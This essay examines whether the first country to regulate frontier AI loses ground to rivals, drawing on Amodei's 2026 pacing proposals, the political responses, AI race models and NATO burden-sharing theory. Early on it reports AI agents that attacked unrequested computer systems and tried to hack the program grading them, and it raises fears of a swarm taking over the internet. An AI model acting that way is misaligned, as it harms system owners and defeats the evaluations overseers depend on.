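# Regulating AI First: Competitive Disadvantage and Whether a Leading Nation Should Pay for Global Safety

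## What the dispute is about

A country that adopts binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) before its competitors may lose business, talent or military advantage to them. Opponents of strict AI rules in the United States and Europe now cite this first-mover disadvantage more than any other argument. Their critics reply that a leading nation can accept such a loss for global safety, just as the United States is commonly thought to bear much of the burden of keeping international peace. The dispute is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

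### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called on the AI industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors (known as recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

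He did not ask for a halt. Under "pacing", as he uses the word, companies go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, covering the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.
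2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult, so the companies would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and that anyone can verify compliance.

Only the first step is unilateral restraint, a limit accepted without waiting for others, and there a company accepts it rather than a country.

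The plan also limits how much democracies can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reading of the essay, reports Amodei's view that they can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. A lead here is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. If the lead were eight months, for illustration, a five-month slowdown would leave democracies three months ahead, while a ten-month slowdown would put China two months ahead.

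Amodei therefore combines restraint at home with pressure abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to ban sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres in other countries. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his forecast that such measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Democracies can spend the added time on safety. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but on his own terms that much time exists only if the lead is already that long, the controls make it that long, or China also slows down.

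Several of Amodei's rivals agreed with his general idea, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). President Donald Trump disagreed. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead. He accepted that guardrails could come later (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). On 14 September he called the warnings a hoax. The next day Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI, which Amodei had not proposed, would make the country lose its edge over China (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

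Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position is less clear. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) describes an event four days before the essay where he made his starkest remark, that nothing else would matter if China were to pull away in AI. Amodei cited Bessent's view in the essay and agreed with it. Afterwards Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they make but that staying ahead of China was important. By early October, in *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026), he was criticising "alarmism" while granting that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. So Amodei and the officials who answered him agree that the lead is worth keeping, but they disagree about whether the United States can safely give up any of it.

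Other critics distrusted those calling for regulation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, spoke of "regulatory capture", meaning that the established companies would write rules to hold back newer ones. Trump suggested instead that the rules would ruin the established companies, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself.

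The essay found little support abroad. China's commerce ministry took it as proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, and its foreign ministry also objected (Associated Press, 2026, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Washington has since shifted its position slightly. In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credited the White House with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators and with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

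### Two claims that can both be true

The dispute is about whether the first country to regulate AI puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, and whether a leading nation should regulate anyway and accept that disadvantage.

The dispute involves two different sorts of claim. The first is a prediction that regulating AI early will put a country at a competitive disadvantage, which evidence on costs, investment and the speed of rivals can confirm or refute. The second is a judgement about whether a leading nation ought to bear that disadvantage for the sake of global safety. Someone can accept the prediction in full and still think the country should regulate first, just as a taxpayer may know exactly what a tax costs and still think it right to pay. Showing that early rules are expensive therefore does not settle whether a country should adopt them, and a good purpose does not reduce their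 expense.

The two do conflict at one point. If the loss is money, a rich country can pay it and the world still benefits. If the loss is the lead itself, accepting it may achieve nothing, because a less careful rival could build the dangerous system a few months later, and the country that held back would have less power to respond. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter is about losing the lead. Amodei accepts the force of that claim. He maintains that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead, so he does not ask the United States to fall behind for the world's sake. The claim that a nation should accept a real loss goes further than anything in his plan.

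### Four kinds of regulation

People on both sides say "regulation" for measures that have little in common.

The mildest rules are transparency duties, which require a developer to publish its safety plans, assess the risks of its models or report serious incidents, but leave it free to build and sell what it likes. Risk assessment is the first of five principles that Amodei proposed in November for a federal law.

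Testing before release goes further, because it can delay a model. How much further depends on who does the testing and whether a bad result can stop the release. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. That same month, Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

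Limits on pace or scale apply to development itself. A law might cap the computing power used to train a model, or impose a waiting period between steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Few proposals are that specific. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defines pacing as choosing how fast development proceeds, faster when institutions can cope and slower when they cannot, and complains that nobody has worked out how to do it. He considers a pause a different and worse idea, since a country that stops may have to restart from a weaker position. Amodei also opposes a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable, although Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support one as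 part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would be conditional restraint, a limit that a country accepts only if named others accept it too.

Outright bans differ importantly in what they forbid. The European Union bans certain uses of AI but leaves the underlying models legal. Some members of the US Congress want to ban anyone from building AI systems of a certain power, namely superintelligent ones. A government can also ban a particular product. In June 2026 the White House barred two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that it relied on export control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI.

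Johnson's objection to a moratorium counts against bans on development and the harshest limits on its pace, but it hardly applies to a duty to publish a risk assessment.

### Three kinds of cost

"Losing" is equally vague. The most obvious loss is the money a company spends on compliance, including lawyers, auditors, testers and paperwork. Much of this cost is the same for large and small firms, so it is a greater burden on small ones, which makes Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture plausible.

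Lost market share and investment are a cost to the country as well as the company. Customers buy from a foreign competitor that released its product sooner, and investors and engineers go where the rules are lighter. This cost is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the investment that would have come without the rule. Share prices are a weak indicator. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait. Investors were evidently not alarmed, but one morning's trading after a voluntary and fairly short delay is poor evidence about a binding law.

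The third disadvantage is a shorter lead, which could have military consequences. Amodei gives the example of China using AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Bauschard objects that a country with a better model must still find the minerals, build the factories and train the units before it can use such drones, and it may lead in one of these things and trail in another. The number of months a country leads by in AI is therefore only a rough measure of its military advantage. Governments still worry about this disadvantage most, because a lost war, unlike a lost market, may be impossible to reverse.

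Different rules impose different burdens. A duty to publish a safety plan mainly costs money, while a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model may be used to develop its successor mainly causes delay. If rivals did not wait too, that delay could cut the lead by two or three months with every generation of models. The expense of paperwork and the danger of military defeat are therefore separate objections, and an argument for one should not be treated as an argument for the other.

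### Why a country might pay too little for safety

Economists have three terms for the reason why a country might do less for safety than the world would want.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the action that caused it. A household that burns damp wood keeps warm while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Similarly, a company that releases an unsafe AI model collects the revenue, while people on another continent may bear part of the damage from a cyberattack carried out with it.

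A global public good benefits all countries, whether or not they helped pay for it. The eradication of smallpox, for example, ended the need for routine vaccination even in countries that gave nothing to the campaign. The campaign succeeded only when the virus was gone from every country. Similarly, one careless AI developer could undo the caution of all the others.

Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. Suppose that a safety measure costs the country adopting it 30 and is worth 100 to the world, of which 20 goes to that country. The measure produces a net gain of 70 for the world but leaves the country 10 worse off, so a government that counts only its own citizens' gains will wait for another country to act, even if it bears no malice. If the country's share of the benefit were 40, it would gain by acting alone, which is one reason the argument about paying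 for global safety focuses on large nations.

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that each would lose ground by slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Sacks replied that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. That is true, but its competitors would still be free to continue.

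### Who has binding rules

Several jurisdictions have already passed laws regulating AI. The table shows these laws as of December 2026. The last column gives the date when each law's first duties apply; some laws take effect in stages.

| Jurisdiction | Law | Adopted or signed | First duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
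| China | Interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 |
| US federal government | No AI-specific safety law | – | – |
| California | SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

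## The case that whoever regulates first loses

The case against regulating first rests on five claims, each dependent on the one before. Rules make AI slower and more expensive to build. Capital, talent and whole companies then move to places with looser rules. Because AI speeds up AI research, a country that falls behind has a harder and harder time catching up. The leading country gains military power and the power to set standards for the rest of the world. A careful country that regulates early therefore gives the lead to a less careful one without making the world safer.

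### Who makes the argument

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned world leaders that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He credited America's open regulatory environment with its lead in AI investment, and said that some companies had blocked European users to avoid the cost of the EU's privacy law. He also said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (also in The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). Vance did not show that light regulation had caused the investment, and America's deep capital markets might explain much of it.

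In December 2023, days after negotiators settled the terms of the EU's AI Act, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, it would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

In August 2026 David Sacks attacked the idea of a federal AI regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the state departments of motor vehicles where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, quotes his prediction of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Sacks thought this delay would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that carmakers and restaurants compete vigorously under safety regulation. Neither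 fact quite answers Sacks's objection, because labelling rules do not make models queue for approval, and restaurants are not in an arms race that they could lose through a three-month delay.

President Trump has used the same reasoning against American states. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that to win the race, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most onerous of those laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. Much of the order concerns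 the burden of complying with fifty different sets of rules, especially for start-ups. That burden is a reason to have one national law, but it is not evidence that a nation loses by regulating before others do.

The later steps of the argument depend on the lead growing over time. In most industries, a company that falls a year behind can hope to catch up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe why AI might be different. A laboratory with better models can use them to build the next version faster, while its growing number of users supplies data that improves the product. If this effect is strong, a three-month delay today could eventually put a country more than three months behind. The leading country would then gain an advantage in intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning, and could write the world's rules from a position of strength.

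Chinese leaders reason in much the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article critical of the argument, notes that President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Beijing's final rules on generative AI, completed in July 2023, kept strict content controls but dropped a plan to license every service in advance. Abiri grants that outsiders must infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. Still, if each government loosens its rules for fear of the other, each can cite the other's loosening as proof that it was right.

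### Three versions of the game

Game theory clarifies what the two sides disagree about. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to restrain AI or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. B's values are the same with the roles swapped.

| Outcome | Racing pays | Racing backfires | Restraint is cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
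| A races alone | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| A restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's best choice | Race | Whatever B does | Restrain |

When racing brings an advantage, A should race whatever B does. If B restrains itself, racing gives A 5 instead of 3, and if B races, it gives A 1 instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a country that restrains itself first gets 0, the worst result, because the other still races.

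Suppose that a country racing alone is likely to suffer an accident that hurts it too, so that its payoff falls from 5 to 2. A would then prefer to restrain as long as B does, because 3 is better than 2. Mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing remains stable too, because a country that restrains alone still gets nothing. With these numbers, A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

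In the last column, restraining alone has also become less damaging, perhaps because the restrained country keeps most of its industry and avoids accidents of its own. Restraint now gives A 3 instead of 2 if B restrains, and 1.5 instead of 1 if B races, so A should restrain whatever B does. If only B races, it still finishes ahead, with 2 to A's 1.5. Whoever regulates first does lose the race, then, but A is better off than if it had raced too. A government that cared only about being ahead would race even with these payoffs, and Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins might suggest that attitude.

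*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The paper models that case as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it, arguing that racing raises the risk of disaster, that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one country's race makes its opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the danger of a shared catastrophe does not affect either side's decision and only the fear that the other will get there first matters. The danger gives a country no reason to hold back if it would suffer the disaster whichever side caused it and could not prevent it by holding back. But a leader's restraint may well lower the chance of disaster, for instance if the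 rival mostly copies what the leader has built, and the danger is then a reason to hold back.

### The original race model

The formal analysis of AI races goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

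A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team gains e by being the one to build it. Its expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × s × e/μ. Against this it must set an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until gain and cost are equal, which gives:

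s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that figure is above 1.

With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams would take full precautions, but five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five would cut that chance to 20 per cent. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because a team gains less by skimping on safety when skill counts for more.

Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams, with μ still at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability (even its own), a 33 per cent risk when each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk when each knows both. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a leader that sees a strong rival close behind does the same. Knowing no capabilities is always at least as safe as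 either alternative, although knowing both can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and μ are both low.

Opponents of early regulation can find support in this model. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks. A law that erodes the lead could therefore undo some of the caution it was meant to enforce. But Armstrong and colleagues included no governments in their model, and each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival that has done so. They proposed building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and added that such cooperation might allow teams to agree on more safety than they would choose alone.

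### What the newer models changed

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later economic model, lets the racers watch and respond to each other. Two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, while a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where continuing would no longer pay even if its rival had stopped. If firms learn this only after a delay, the rival of a firm that stops may not respond in time, and one possible outcome is a race that continues until disaster.

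Trust also matters, by which Fudenberg and Koh mean a firm's confidence that its rival is rational and not a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, both firms always race until disaster strikes. With a moderate amount, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can do harm here, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops is tempted to let the rival stop first. These results don't contradict the older finding about information, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how strong their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can still change course.

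Two months later the same economists published a model that comes closer to pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the best AI gets ahead of safety. The outcome depends on how dangerous that is, and it resembles the three columns of the table above:

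- At low risk, racing is stable and lasting mutual pacing is not.
- At middling risk, both are stable. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but neither can bring that about alone.
- At high risk, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

In one of their worked examples, a leader facing middling risk slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced throughout, a loss of about 1.5 per cent. The parameters are illustrative, so the example shows only that the loss from going first can be small.

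Even when risk is high, the leader keeps racing if safety research is far enough behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because firms that hide their newest models for a time before release can cheat and build a lead before anyone notices. When risk is moderate, pacing may survive only if that hidden period is short. Amodei's embedded evaluators could therefore serve a strategic purpose as well as a safety one, by letting rivals know sooner that a firm had cheated. Fudenberg and Koh's model describes profit-maximising firms, and they suggest only that it might apply to the United States and China.

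Choi and colleagues question whether going first is an advantage. In their model, two firms can each release an AI product now, or test it privately and release it later. A firm that releases early wins a larger share of the market, but it also reveals whether its product is safe. Because AI systems have so much in common, the rival then learns something about its own product without having to release it. When the risk is fairly low, both firms rush to release. When it is higher, each may hold back in the hope that the other will go first and make the mistakes. When it is higher still, neither releases early.

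A country that holds back might benefit in the same way from accidents abroad. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and so prevent further harm. That assumption is more realistic for a faulty medical chatbot than for a system that has escaped its makers' control. A foreign accident could also damage the country that held back, for example by destroying its power grid, and the lessons would then be of little use.

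### When companies can leave

These models include racers but no regulators, which Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold add in *AI regulation* (2025). In their game, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. The government can pursue the evaders or tolerate them, and a company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave the market. Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship, and Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

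When governments set different rules for AI, companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving, or threatening to move, to wherever the rules are loosest. The threat can work even if no company moves. Lancieri and colleagues argue that the French company Mistral partly succeeded in shaping EU policy to suit its own interests, and that Trump's deregulation makes strict rules harder to keep elsewhere because it encourages companies to move to the United States.

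Governments can respond by extending their laws to conduct abroad, but if every country does this, companies must build separate products for separate markets and lose economies of scale. Lancieri and colleagues think countries will mostly accept this loss where they see a strategic interest, such as in computing power or training data, and will cooperate only in selected areas. They consider a worldwide agreement unlikely in the near future and also doubt that other countries will simply adopt Europe's rules.

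How easily a company can escape a law by moving depends on what the law covers. A developer that moves from Paris to Texas must still obey European rules on products sold in Europe, unless it gives up its European customers. But it can avoid a French limit on training by training its models in Texas. The fear that companies will leave is therefore better founded for limits on development than for rules on sales, and for a small market than for one the size of the EU.

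### Three premises and their defence

Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", which means winning the race first and fixing the problems afterwards. He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and deregulation makes a country more secure on balance. He rejects all three premises, but each has a better defence than he acknowledges.

Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear quickly because researchers change jobs, companies publish their models and training gets cheaper. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent in the thirteen months to February 2025. A defender of racing would answer that public chatbots are a poor guide to what laboratories have in private, and that a lead need not last. If AI is about to automate AI research, being a few months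 ahead at the right moment might be enough. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the case for racing only if there is no such decisive moment, because if there is one, a short lead makes delay more dangerous.

Abiri's evidence on the burden of regulation comes largely from other industries. The median time that American regulators take to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and he takes this as proof that well-designed regulation can be quick. He adds that Chinese companies face rules too, since a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, as when American banking reforms after the financial crisis fell hardest on small banks. Someone who believes that whoever regulates first loses could reply that a ten-month review is still longer than the eight-month lead used earlier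 as an illustration, and that the Chinese government can waive its own assessments whenever it likes. This is a good argument against requiring licences before release, but not against requiring companies to publish a safety plan.

Security is the hardest of the three to settle. Abiri believes that a deregulated race spreads dangerous abilities to everyone, because thieves steal models, companies give them away and users strip out their safeguards. Nobody could recall an AGI that escaped control. Defenders of racing reply that somebody will build such systems anyway, so democracies should build them first and give them democratic values. They also say that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to today's models and still cannot stop them from deceiving people. He points to biologists, who agreed in 1975 on strict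 precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms and then did decades of productive research. A defender might add that a government can guard its companies' models against theft without slowing their training, so light regulation need not mean weak security.

People still disagree about where the danger comes from. If a powerful AI will do what its owner wants, it matters enormously who owns it, and the column in which racing is worthwhile may be close to the truth. But a country gains little by building such a system first if nobody can yet control it.

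## The case that a leading nation should pay, and the comparison with American spending on peace

The economic case for asking a leading nation to go first starts with self-interest. A country gains by paying for a global public good alone if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost.

### When one country pays for everyone

Suppose a safety measure costs 100 and is worth 120 to the leading country and 20 to each of ten others. The leader will pay the whole cost because it still gains 20, and the others will pay nothing because they get their 20 either way. The world gains 220, of which 200 goes to countries that paid nothing. The leader may resent this, but it would be 20 worse off if it refused to pay.

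If the measure is worth only 80 to the leader, nobody pays. The leader would lose 20 by acting alone and any of the others would lose 80, so the countries together give up a benefit of 280 to save 100. If two of the small countries put in 15 each and the leader put in 70, the measure would go ahead and all three would gain. But every small country would rather be one of the eight that pay nothing.

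A leading nation has a self-interested reason to pay 100 for something worth 120 to it. If the thing is worth only 80 to it, paying 100 is a sacrifice and needs another reason, such as a duty to foreigners. Most of the scholarship on leading states explains spending that benefits the leader on balance, although people often cite it in support of sacrifices.

Even a leader with good reason to pay for safety will buy too little of it. Suppose that a second, stricter measure also costs 100, and is worth 60 to the leader and 15 to each of the others. The world would gain 110 after the cost, but the leader will stop after the first measure because it would lose 40 on the second.

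The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this logic to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated deterrence as a public good among allies, since a force that discourages an attack on one member helps to protect them all. Each member buys defence until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that member alone. Because this leaves out the benefit to the other members, the alliance as a whole buys too little. A big country has more to protect and so buys more. A small ally gets most of the protection it wants from the big country's forces, so it buys very little.

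Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predicted that large members would spend both more money and a larger share of their income on defence. NATO's figures for 1964 broadly fitted this prediction. The United States spent about 9 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg less than 2 per cent. Portugal was small and spent heavily, but it was fighting wars in its African colonies, which did nothing for its allies. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that the gap came from differences in national interest, so lecturing the small members about their duty was unlikely to close it. They thought an agreement to split the cost of each additional unit of defence would do more.

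The pattern later weakened. Todd Sandler and John Forbes, in *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980), linked the change to NATO's shift from threatening all-out nuclear retaliation to relying more on conventional troops. A nuclear threat can cover every ally at once, but a tank division mainly protects the stretch of border where it is stationed. As defence became less of a public good, the smaller allies had more reason to buy their own.

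The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made a broader case for a leader in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), which asks why the slump of 1929 became so deep and lasted so long. He thought the world economy needs one country to keep its market open to goods that nobody else will buy, to go on lending abroad in bad times, and to supply emergency credit in a panic. Britain had done these things before the First World War but could no longer afford to, and the United States had the money but was unwilling. Congress raised tariffs in 1930, American lending abroad largely stopped, and when Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, the foreign loans meant to save it were too small and came too late. The monthly imports of 75 countries fell from about $3 billion in January 1929 to less than $1 billion four years later, though falling prices explain part of that drop.

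Political scientists turned Kindleberger's account into hegemonic stability theory, according to which an open and peaceful international order depends on one dominant state willing to bear much of its cost. Robert Keohane objected in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions built by a dominant state can sustain cooperation after that state declines, because they help governments bargain and check on one another. Duncan Snidal, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), pointed out that a few middle-sized states can do together what one large state does alone, as the three contributors do in the example above. He added that a dominant state is not necessarily a benefactor, since it may use its strength to make others pay.

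Those objections suggest that the world can manage without a single leader. The 1930s also show that a country large enough to lead may not do so. The United States had by far the largest economy in 1929, and Kindleberger thought it had a strong interest in stability, but its government did not act on that interest until much later.

### What the United States spends on security

The United States did take on the role after 1945, and its military spending is the usual evidence. The table gives figures for 2024 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the most widely used source.

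| Country | Military spending (US$ billion) | Share of GDP | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 997 | 3.4% | 37% |
| China (estimate) | 314 | 1.7% | 12% |
| Russia (estimate) | 149 | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Germany | 88.5 | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| United Kingdom | 81.8 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Japan | 55.3 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| World | 2,718 | 2.5% | 100% |

NATO's members together spent $1,506 billion that year. The United States accounted for about two thirds of this and the European members for 30 per cent. Some American allies also help pay for the US forces on their soil. South Korea agreed to contribute about 1.5 trillion won for 2026, a little over $1 billion, and Japan pays roughly 211 billion yen a year.

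Only part of the $997 billion can be counted as spending on world peace, because a United States with no allies would still keep nuclear weapons, a navy and an army. Nobody can say exactly how much of the budget it would save by defending only itself.

The allies' share is rising. In 2014 only three NATO members spent 2 per cent of GDP on defence, the alliance's guideline. By 2025 NATO expected all of its members with armed forces to reach it. At a summit in The Hague that June, they pledged to spend 5 per cent by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent going to core defence and up to 1.5 per cent to related needs such as infrastructure and cyber defence. Spain said it could meet its military obligations with about 2.1 per cent. If the others meet the pledge, many will spend a larger share of GDP on core defence than the United States did in 2024.

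The allies have not grown relative to the United States, so size does not explain this change. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made defence more urgent, and Donald Trump made American protection less certain. Poland, which borders both Ukraine and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, already spends more than 4 per cent of its GDP on defence. The country with the most to lose will sometimes pay the most relative to its GDP, even if it is far from the largest.

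### Whether it buys peace, and whether it pays

The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War. Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth give American commitments much of the credit in *Don't Come Home, America* (2013), and Brooks and Wohlforth developed the case in *America Abroad* (2016). In their view, an American guarantee discourages attacks on allies and restrains the allies. Japan and South Korea, for example, have less reason to arm against each other or to build nuclear weapons. The United States also gains influence, because countries that rely on it for protection are more willing to accommodate it on trade and finance. Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that withdrawing would save much, since the United States might have to return at greater expense once a war had begun.

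Barry Posen reached the opposite conclusion in *Restraint* (2014). He argued that rich allies spend too little on defence because the United States spends so much, and that some partners take risks they would avoid if they had to face the consequences alone. He also thought that a large military presence abroad creates enemies and tempts Washington into unnecessary wars. The wars after the attacks of September 2001 support this last point. Brown University's Costs of War project put their cost to the United States at about $8 trillion. Posen would keep a strong navy and nuclear deterrent, withdraw most forces stationed abroad, and spend about 2.5 per cent of GDP.

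The effect of American alliances on peace is hard to measure because there is no world without them to use as a comparison. Nuclear weapons, trade and the memory of two world wars were present over the same period, and each may have helped to keep the peace. The alliances' economic returns are a little easier to study.

*Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly as Much as You Think)* (2013), by Daniel Drezner, examines three ways in which military dominance might make a country richer. It might attract private investors looking for safety, but Drezner found little evidence that it does. It might lead allies to make economic concessions in return for protection, but he found good evidence of this only for periods when two superpowers competed, as in the Cold War. It might also help keep the world economy stable and open, which benefits the leader along with other countries. Drezner found the strongest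 evidence for these shared benefits, but he thought military power played only a supporting part in producing them.

*Estimating the Value of Overseas Security Commitments* (2016), a study by Daniel Egel and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, gave a much more favourable answer. They compared the United States' trade with different countries over several decades, using statistical methods to separate the effect of treaties and troops from other influences, such as the size of each economy and the distance between them. They estimated that halving American commitments could reduce the country's yearly trade, excluding trade with Canada and Mexico, by as much as $577 billion. It could also reduce GDP by about $490 billion, more than three times what the government would save.

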